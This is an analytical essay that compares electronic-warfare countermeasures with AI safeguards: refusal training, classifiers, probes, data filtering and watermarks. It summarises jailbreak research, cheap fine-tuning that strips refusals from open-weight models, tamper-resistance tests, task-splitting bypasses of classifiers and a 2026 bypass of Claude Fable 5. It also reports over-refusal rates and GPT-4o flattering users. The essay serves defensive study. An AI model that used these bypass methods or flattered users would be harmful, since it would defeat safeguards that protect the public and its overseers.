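The Type 80 radar could not avoid jamming by the carcinotron because its frequencies were fixed. Germany's SN-2 fighter radar failed for the same reason. After the RAF captured a set, the Germans could not quickly change the wavelength in hundreds of aircraft.

Window hurt Germany's gunners for longer than its fighter pilots because the gunners relied on a single cue, the Würzburg radar, and on most nights had no good substitute for it. The pilots could also search by eye.

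SN-2 also broke a rule from cryptography known as Kerckhoffs's principle. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has the whole system except the key. An army can change a key in a day, but the mechanism takes years to replace, and it is in every copy of the equipment and known to many people.

Spies can reveal how equipment works even if the enemy never captures it. Nicholas Prager, an RAF sergeant who serviced electronic warfare equipment, gave Czech intelligence photographs of manuals for the V-bombers, the British nuclear bomber force that included the Vulcans. The manuals covered jammers and a tail-warning radar. A court sentenced him to 12 years in prison in 1971. The RAF could not replace the radar's design the way it could have replaced a cryptographic key. The military GPS signal follows Kerckhoffs's principle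 much more closely than the radar did. The United States has published the signal's frequencies and underlying code, and adds encryption to protect it. Someone who steals a working receiver may get the current keys, but those expire.

Reserve modes are useful only while they stay secret, which seems to violate the principle. Unlike with SN-2, though, the defender expects to lose the secret and has a replacement ready. He can use a mode and then replace it, much as he would a key, though a new mode is far more expensive to make.

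| Design | What it makes the attacker pay | How it is eventually beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Keyed spreading and frequency hopping | Power in proportion to the width of the band | A jammer that is close or strong enough, or a stolen key |
| Several sensors or bands | A separate jammer for each, with its weight and electricity | One countermeasure that works on all of them, or a strike on a shared control center |
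| Locating and homing on the jammer | The risk of losing the jammer whenever it transmits | Short bursts, decoys, or jammers too cheap to be worth a missile |
| Leaving the contested channel | Jammers that no longer work, plus nets, guns and concealment | Drift, snagged or costly fiber, and physical defenses |
| Reserve modes and reprogramming | New interception and analysis for every change | Exposure of each mode, or an attacker who adapts faster |

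## Refusal training on hosted and open-weight models

Several of the defenses that lasted in electronic warfare let the defender change a key or a setting after the attacker had studied the equipment. Refusal training puts the safeguard in the model's parameters, so the defender can change it only while controlling them. The developer of a hosted model keeps that control, but the developer of an open-weight model gives it up at release and has to get the safeguard right before then.

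### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns only to predict text, and at that stage it has little tendency to refuse requests. Developers usually begin refusal training with examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. The set can be small; the experiments in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used between 256 and 2,048 examples. Developers often follow this with preference training, which shifts the model toward answers that people rate highly.

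Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a newer method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. It teaches the model to reason over a written policy. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that a strong reasoning model receives a request and the relevant safety rules, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Developers train the final model on this material so that it learns to work out which rule applies.

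OpenAI has also changed what the training rewards. A question about how a poison affects the body may come from a nursing student or a poisoner, and a model that can only accept or refuse will either turn away the student or help the poisoner. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalizes unsafe content in the answer in proportion to its severity and gives credit for help that stays within the rules. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, which it trained this way, was safer on such ambiguous requests than its earlier model o3, and more helpful.

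All of these methods teach the model a tendency to refuse, but that tendency has gaps. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarizes two explanations from earlier work by Wei and colleagues. First, training pushes the model to be both helpful and safe, and an attacker can phrase a request so that helpfulness outweighs safety. Second, the model learned language from an enormous range of text but learned to refuse from a much narrower set, so it can understand requests in forms that its refusal training never covered.

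### What refusal costs the developer

Refusal training on a few thousand examples costs little compared with building the model. The larger drawback is that each update that makes the model refuse one request also affects its response to similar ones, so the model may start to treat a question about how to kill a frozen computer program like one about killing a person. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the probability of refusing ordinary requests rose to about 10 percent during the early and middle phases of safety training.

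Safety training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Developers want models to decline both harmful requests and questions they don't know the answer to, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the two orders of training these behaviors. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests first and to admit ignorance second produced high refusal rates but substantially reduced its general ability. The opposite order preserved that ability and still produced both kinds of refusal.

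*Refuse without Refusal* compared models trained on stock refusal phrases with models trained only on the reasons for refusing. The second group had fewer false refusals at every training set size, so some false refusals come from how developers train models, and developers can reduce them by changing the training. None of these papers estimates the cost of false refusals or lost ability, so nobody can yet calculate a cost-exchange ratio for refusal training.

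### Jailbreaks priced in computing operations

The attacker's effort is easier to measure. FAR.AI measured jailbreaks in dollars, and the UK AI Security Institute measured them in expert hours. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count computing operations, which do not depend on hardware or provider prices. A language model processes each token, or word fragment, with roughly two operations per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore performs about 4 trillion operations to write a 250-token answer.

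The team tested ten open-weight models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The harmful requests came from two public benchmarks, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, and the attacker had up to ten tries at each request. The main measure is the average computation used per request by the time the attack has succeeded on half the requests.

Template attacks, which put a request into ready-made wording, were generally the cheapest of the three kinds tested. The results for Tulu 3 8B are the most informative, because its makers released a version from each of four training stages:

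| Stage of Tulu 3 8B | Operations to 50% success, HarmBench | Operations to 50% success, JailbreakBench | Success within ten tries, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2 trillion | 9.0 trillion | 100% |
| After training on examples | 52.4 trillion | 51.8 trillion | 50% |
| After preference training | 40.9 trillion | 37.1 trillion | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 25.7 trillion | 27.3 trillion | 90% |

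Training on examples made the model almost six times as expensive to break. The next two training stages removed about half of that protection. The last stage, which produced the finished model, rewarded answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

The other two kinds of attack showed a similar pattern. One uses a second model to rewrite the request after each failure, and the other uses the target's own parameters to search for text that breaks it. Neither reached 50 percent success against the version trained on examples, but both did against the two later versions. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that the final stage's all-or-nothing rewards may have displaced careful refusals, but they did not test these explanations. The results also cover only one family of models, Tulu 3, and the two benchmarks share some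 requests, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Still, a developer that tests its safeguards midway through training can't assume that the finished model will be as robust.

Even the highest figure for template attacks, 52.4 trillion operations, is a small amount of computation. A processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second would finish it in about half a second.

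The absolute figures may be too low, and they are less reliable than the ranking of the stages. The stated method counts the computation of a judge model that decides whether each attempt succeeded. That judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per attempt, which by the same rule takes about 32 trillion operations, more than three times the total for the base model. But adding a full judgment to each of ten attempts would raise the highest total to only about 370 trillion operations, or less than four seconds of computation.

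### Uneven protection

Larger models were harder to break, mainly with the parameter-based search, the more computing-intensive attack. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the computing needed for this search rose twentyfold, while the computing needed for template attacks rose only by a factor of 2.8. Part of any such increase is unrelated to robustness, because a larger model takes more computing to run on any request. Template attacks still succeeded within ten tries on 94 percent of requests against the larger model, compared with 99 percent against the smaller.

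Extra safety training helped against some attacks and hurt against others. Breaking Qwen3 4B by rewriting took 45 trillion operations with the extra training, up from 31 trillion without it. But the parameter-based search, which never reached 50 percent against the ordinary version, did so against the safety-trained one at 189 trillion. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the extra training used attacks in natural language, whereas the search often produces strings that no person would write. Wei and colleagues described this gap between what a model can process and what its refusal training covered.

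Protection also varied about fivefold by subject in the safety-trained model. Harassment took the most operations to break and cybercrime the fewest. On cybercrime and on chemical and biological topics, template attacks achieved more success per operation against the safety-trained model than against the ordinary one. A single average would hide these differences, and developers would most want protection on cybercrime and weapons.

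### Why these models do not stand for frontier systems

The figure of half a second of computing comes from small models that ran without classifiers or account checks on hardware the attacker controlled, so it does not apply to Claude or GPT. The developer of a hosted model keeps its parameters private, which rules out a direct parameter-based search, and can close an account after repeated attempts. The UK AI Security Institute needed more than seven hours of expert work to break one guarded model, so labor can matter far more than computing.

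Other limits of the study bias its results in the opposite direction. It did not include adaptive attacks, which would probably have cost less or succeeded more often. The judge was a small automated model that gave every success the same weight, however useful the answer was.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. To test this, Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attack text on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried it on Qwen3 8B as a stand-in for a closed system. The attack had modest success, working on 15 percent of HarmBench requests and 6 percent of JailbreakBench requests, and the success rate leveled off even when more computing went into the search.

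### Open weights leave no second move

The developer of a hosted model can undo a bad release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could not have recalled that model, and users can also switch off any monitors or filters that come with it.

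The refusals inside the model are almost as easy to remove. Fine-tuning, which means retraining a finished model on a small amount of new data, can undo them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough, and a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes. Refusal training seems to leave what the model knows largely intact, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes safety training as often acting like a "wrapper" around existing abilities.

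*The Open-Weight Paradox* draws a different conclusion from the same experiment. It argues that restricting open weights would leave part of the problem in place, because the 20-cent attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers retrain. This is a fair objection to treating the weakness as unique to open models, but a hosting company can inspect the training data, reject the job and delete the altered model. Attackers may get past these measures by disguising the data, though the developer of an open-weight model cannot take them at all.

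Sharing makes the cost asymmetry worse, because once one person has removed the refusals from a model and uploaded the result, others only have to download it. Casper and colleagues report that developers have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

Refusal training on open-weight models still has some use. Many users have neither the skill nor the wish to alter a model, and a refusal will stop some of them. The training offers little protection against someone determined to cause harm.

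### Training a model to resist retraining

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presented TAR, a method for making that removal harder. During training, the researchers repeatedly simulated an attacker retraining the model, then adjusted the original so that the simulated attack achieved less. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters after a small batch of text. Earlier safeguards had failed after a handful of steps. The team tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, including some that had broken earlier versions of it.

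The results held up poorly when others tested the method. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defenses. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that loses those abilities is of little use. Under the most effective attack on each model, all 21 scored above 0.74, including the five with added defenses.

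TAR lowered that worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on the general test, while the undefended model scored about 45 percent. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it reduced the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two.

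Most of these tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter, so size alone does not seem to make models harder to alter.

Some defenses worked against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps and made only 2 percent of the training data harmful, a defense called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. It failed against the full-strength attack, and an attacker can choose to train for longer. Such a defense might still protect a company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while adapting it, which can happen even with harmless data.

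Designers' tests of their own defenses are a poor guide to how much further training those defenses can withstand. According to Casper and colleagues, designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while the best defense under outside testing lasted several hundred steps. Attackers can vary many settings, and designers may not try the combination that defeats the defense.

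### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If safety training only suppresses an ability without removing it, a developer might do better to prevent the model from acquiring it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering a model's pretraining text. They listed terms associated with biological threats and flagged every document containing at least two of them. In one version, they removed all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training set. In another, they used a small classifier to review the flagged documents from the last part of training and restored the harmless ones.

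The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered text. These models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about biology relevant to weapons, and about as well on unrelated subjects. To test whether this effect would last, the researchers retrained the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training did.

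That attack took about 17 hours on two processors. At an assumed $4 per processor-hour, it would cost $136, so an attacker could afford to continue. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the amount is small in absolute terms, but they expect training data to be the main obstacle. Their attack used an existing research collection of 24,453 documents. Producing that collection, along with related datasets and tests, had cost more than $200,000. An attacker without such a collection might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help.

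The filtering took a day and a half on 80 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, which would cost about $11,500 at the same assumed price. If the attacker has to spend $20,000 on data, the cost-exchange ratio is roughly 1.7, in the defender's favor. But filtering costs grow with the amount of text, so a developer with thirty times as much would pay about $346,000, and the ratio against a single attacker would fall to about 0.06. It would fall further if someone published a suitable dataset or a retrained model. The estimate leaves out the researchers' wages and whatever the model loses by knowing less biology. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether needing data would hold attackers back much.

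### Where filtering falls short

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the same kind of question. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, stopped the models from using the passage, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Someone who already has the right passage may not need much help from the model, so this weakness matters most when the model can find and combine material better than the attacker could.

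Filtering also seems to keep models from learning specific knowledge, but not from picking up harmful behavior. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a willingness to be rude or comply with harmful requests can arise from almost any text. Cybersecurity poses another problem, because much of what defenders need to know is also useful to intruders.

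The evidence from larger models is mixed. According to Casper and colleagues, one study found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. They think this suggests that the details of the filter matter, but developers publish too little about their filters to compare them precisely. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weak for their size, and the tests used multiple-choice questions rather than practical tasks.

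### Follow-ups in 2026

Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to improve on document filters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens, because dangerous passages often occur in otherwise useful documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained in reverse for one step on some of the removed text, making the model worse at predicting it.

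They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. For models with about 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering of whole documents, 0.23 million after filtering of individual tokens, and 2.09 million after the new method. The new method's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times for the smallest model to 20 times for the largest, although the largest used a slightly different setting. General performance fell slightly, and somewhat more in biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep.

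Even a twentyfold increase adds little delay. At the speed of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, 2.09 million tokens would take about seven minutes. Document filtering alone also looks far weaker here than it did there, where models withstood 300 million tokens. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and tests. It may be much easier to relearn how to predict medical prose as well as an unfiltered model does than to relearn the facts needed to answer specialist questions. Until researchers agree on what counts as recovery, the number of tokens a model withstands is a poor guide to how long a safeguard would delay someone who wanted a working procedure.

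*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes testing models under hostile retraining as uncommon. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

Filtering may be more useful on hosted models, where its main weakness could become an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep sensitive biology out of the model and put it in a separate database that the model could consult only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would get full answers, but if a jailbreaker got past the refusals, the model still wouldn't have learned the material. The developer could also change who has access at any time, which it can't do once the knowledge is in parameters that anyone can download.

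## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A separate classifier also lets the developer of a hosted model change a safeguard at any time. Retraining the classifier doesn't change the main model, so it can't damage the model's other abilities. But the developer has to pay to run the classifier. Anthropic has published costs and attack results for successive versions of one such system. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the cost of running the system fell from about 24 percent of the cost of running the model to about 1 percent.

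### From a written list to a classifier

Anthropic calls the written lists behind its classifiers a constitution. In the chemical weapons version that Sharma and colleagues published, the allowed list is the longer one and includes phishing scams and counterfeit money, because this classifier is meant to stop only chemical weapons. Other safeguards have to handle other harms.

The team wrote the sample questions and answers with a version of Claude without refusal training, because an ordinary model would have declined to write the harmful half. The team removed accidental refusals, then made more samples by translating the originals, rewording them and recasting them in known jailbreak styles. A language model also generated new attacks. The team then added a large collection of harmless material and trained the classifiers on the combined data. Larger classifiers, more data and more kinds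 of rewording each improved the results. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the lists and generate fresh data without collecting examples by hand.

The output classifier scores an answer while the model is still writing it, so the classifier can't retract text the user has already read. In Sharma and colleagues' test of about 10,000 attacks, the system blocked 96.7 percent, but in 117 cases it cut off the answer only after harmful content had appeared.

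### Setting the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks an exchange. Suppose a farmer's question about pesticide safety scores 0.3 and a disguised attack scores 0.4. A threshold of 0.35 blocks only the attack. Lowering it to 0.25 also blocks the farmer's question, and raising it to 0.5 lets both through. In practice, the scores of attacks and harmless questions overlap, so no threshold separates them completely. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a classifier whose scores overlap less.

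Sharma and colleagues first decided that the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false refusal rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. They then tried combinations of input and output thresholds and chose the one that caught the most attacks within that limit and two others.

For riskier models, Anthropic has accepted many more false refusals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers deliberately block so that an attack has to look very innocent to get through. The company made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, it went further in biology, blocking almost all queries and sending them to a less capable model. This may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in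 biology.

A developer can also apply different safeguards to different users. Anthropic offers vetted organizations a version of the same model, called Mythos, with looser safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. These arrangements reduce false refusals for trusted users without weakening the safeguard for everyone, but the developer must know who its users are.

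### The first version and its two tests

For the first test of its classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report had seemed to, but its method relied on a fault in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

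However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. The team therefore built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer allowed list and new thresholds. They tested it on 5,681 automated attacks that used methods left out of the training data. The system blocked 95 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for chemistry questions.

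The practical version added 23.7 percent to computing costs. The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and about 600 tokens of answer, so about 97 percent of what the classifiers read was input. Input can include long documents and earlier parts of the conversation.

Human red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking a version that refused 44 percent of traffic. The version that was practical for a company to use faced only automated attacks. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty program for the first generation of classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

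The team also compared the prototype's classifiers with refusal training, using a sample of the attacks from the bounty program. About 16 percent succeeded against a model with no safeguards and 14 percent against one with refusal training. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2 percent, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 percent. The success rate was low even without safeguards because many red-teamers had changed the questions' meaning while trying to get around the classifiers.

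### What partial answers are worth

Some harmful information did get through, so its value to an attacker matters. Sharma and colleagues imagine a novice who must complete a series of steps, with a 95 percent chance of success on each when he has a full answer and 50 percent when he has half the detail. Their best red-teamer's results suggest a 60 percent chance of a full answer and a 40 percent chance of a partial one. His chance of completing each step is then:

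*0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77*

A modest loss of detail at each step almost rules out success in a long process. Over 50 steps, an attacker with an unguarded model succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. With the guarded model, the probability falls to 0.77⁵⁰, or about 2 in a million.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the novice gets only one try at each step. If he can notice a failure, ask again and repeat the step, his chances are much better. Some steps are also far harder than others, and he may already know how to do the easy ones. Sharma and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration.

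### Four systems compared

Some attacks got past the first version's separate classifiers by hiding the request or disguising the answer, but they also made the answers worse. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under another. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

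They then compared four systems. The first was their own rebuild of the 2025 design, with its compute use set at 100. The second used one "exchange classifier" that read each answer together with its question. The third put a classifier that used less compute in front of the exchange classifier, and the fourth replaced that added classifier with a probe.

| System | Relative computing cost | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
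|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model read the answers. It also halved the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks against the old pair that got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

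Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original system's 0.38 percent. But the rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent, so most of the drop does not come from the new designs. It may come from better training or thresholds, or from measuring different traffic.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a cascade, a cheap first stage screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to an expensive second stage. The average cost per exchange is:

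*cost = first stage + (share passed on × second stage)*

In the two-stage system, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average total is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units, less than half the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.333 ÷ 0.433, or about 77 percent, of that total, so even a free second stage would save less than a quarter.

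Running the second classifier on all traffic would have used about 27.8 ÷ 0.433, or 64, units of compute on the table's scale. The final system's probe uses almost no compute and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier, so the total should be about 0.055 × 64, or 3.5, which matches the reported figure.

The cascade alone accounts for a factor of about 2.3 in the fall from 150 to 27.8 between the second system and the third. The rest came from a newer second-stage classifier and more efficient engineering.

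The first stage can raise many false alarms because it only sends exchanges to the second stage, and the user gets a refusal only if that stage flags them too. Its misses are more serious, since an attack that gets past it never reaches the better classifier. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the two-stage system's first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their earlier red-teaming. This protects less well against new kinds of attack.

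### Why a probe costs almost nothing

For each token, a language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, in each layer. Normally it uses them to produce the next token and then discards them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange looks.

Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 27 billion parameters. It has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, or about 188,000 numbers per token. A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many, because it has to process the text from the beginning instead of reusing work that the main model has already done.

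Training such a probe is harder than running it. Each training label marks a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe must score every token, and a harmful answer can begin exactly like a harmless one. The team's method puts most of the weight on the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe does not learn to score harmless openings as harmful. It also averages scores over 16 tokens so that one stray high score does not cut off a harmless answer.

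The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts were not in the training data. On its own, the probe did almost as well as the second-stage classifier and better than the smaller first-stage one, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining it with the second-stage classifier worked better than using either alone. The final system scores each exchange that the probe passes on by weighting the probe's score at 55 percent and the classifier's at 45 percent.

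### Why their errors differ

An outside classifier processes only the text, which an attacker can disguise. The main model must still decode the disguised request to give a useful answer, and the probe reads the activations in which this decoding happens. Anthropic argues that manipulating these activations will be much harder for an attacker than disguising a request.

The measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The scores of the probe and the second-stage classifier were less closely correlated than those of the two outside classifiers, which suggests that the probe often misses different attacks than the second-stage classifier does. Radar defenders benefit similarly from using two frequency bands, provided the same foil doesn't work against both. But the probe and the second-stage classifier were trained on largely the same data, so both could be weak on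 a subject missing from the written lists.

If running a model costs a developer $10 million a month, classifiers that add 23.7 percent cost $2.37 million, while ones that add 1 percent cost $100,000. If the attacker's costs stayed the same, the cost-exchange ratio for this running expense would improve almost 24-fold. The comparison is not exact, because the 1 percent figure assumes traffic to Claude Opus 4, which is more expensive than the model in the 2025 test, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage. The table avoids this problem by comparing the systems with one another, and there the cost fell by a factor of about 29.

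### How strong is the final system?

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, but no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions.

One vulnerability is too few to establish that the final system is stronger than the two before it. If it had been no better than the old pair of classifiers, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12 percent chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that reading questions and answers together helped.

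Anthropic also changed the rules between tests. For the last two systems, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also reduced rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions and stopped charging for queries. The higher top reward and the marking guides should have made universal jailbreaks easier to find. But free queries may have encouraged participants to send more careless ones, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries without making the safeguard stronger. The fall in cost is therefore much better established than the fall in vulnerabilities.

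The clearest contrary evidence is that experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though Cunningham and colleagues say that this took substantial effort and automated tools. In 569,000 queries, nobody in the program found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Even a bounty program of that size therefore can't show that a system has no universal jailbreak. The final system has a stronger first stage, but the paper reports no comparable attack on it by those experts.

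In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack on the best-defended systems. The attack took months to develop, then cost a few hundred dollars in queries to run and raised a very large number of flags.

### A bypass and its repair in June 2026

Claude Fable 5 went through a full countermeasure cycle within weeks of its release on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. The US government learned of their report and, on June 12, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone.

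According to *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the model returned the next day. The countermeasure appeared in about three days, and the repair took less than three weeks. By comparison, it took about six months for German night fighters to get a radar that Window did not affect.

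The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had also gone 19 days without selling access to the model, which may have cost it far more than the computing for any classifier. The most important question for the cost-exchange ratio is whether the repair closed the whole class of attacks, and a 99 percent success rate against one technique does not establish that.

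Anthropic regards the bypass as minor. In its tests, much weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the comparison with weaker models is the right one, since a jailbreak adds little danger if it unlocks only what other models already provide. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a similar earlier dispute, in which a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch and the company denied that it was real.

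### Results from autumn 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic was using the probe-and-classifier design against cyberattacks as well as weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic for cybersecurity content and a second model that helps decide what to block. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests, so a false alarm usually gives the user a weaker answer instead of none. Fable 5.1 blocked less defensive coding work than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5 did.

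Three outside companies tested the new safeguards under contract:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker, on 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploit; useful information on 2 questions |

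These results are good, but the tests were fairly short. Trajectory Labs spent less than a twentieth of the time that red-teamers had spent on the January 2026 system. In 10 of its 11 candidate breaks, the testers had divided a task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow individually, a problem that a better threshold would not solve. Four of these sessions ended in a working exploit, with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. Still, a classifier that judges each conversation separately can't detect a purpose that is apparent only across several conversations.

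OpenAI says that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, handle context across conversations better. The previous generation, GPT-5.6, already had classifiers that check the model's activations for signs of cyberattacks. For Astra, OpenAI also strengthened refusal training. In OpenAI's own tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures appear to measure the models' own refusals. If so, the classifiers are probably a large part of why FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

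## Watermarks in AI-generated text and images

Refusal training and classifiers act before the user has a complete answer. A watermark has to work after the text or image has left the developer's servers, when anyone with a copy can edit it. The developer can improve the watermark in future output but can't repair it in text or images already in circulation, much as it can't repair an open-weight model after release.

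### How a text watermark works

At most points in a text, a language model could choose any of several next words. The method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) hides a pattern in these choices. Real systems work on tokens, but the steps are easier to follow with whole words.

Before the model picks each word, a random number generator seeded with a secret key and the last few words divides the vocabulary into a marked list and an unmarked one. The software then raises the score of every marked word by a fixed amount, δ, which multiplies its odds against each unmarked word by e^δ (about 7.4 if δ is 2). Because the lists change with each word, no particular word turns up suspiciously often.

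This has little effect where only one word fits. Suppose an unmarked word has a 99.9 percent chance of coming next and all the alternatives are marked. The factor of 7.4 raises the alternatives' combined chance from 0.1 percent to about 0.7 percent. The model still almost always writes the right word, which is unmarked and so adds nothing to the watermark.

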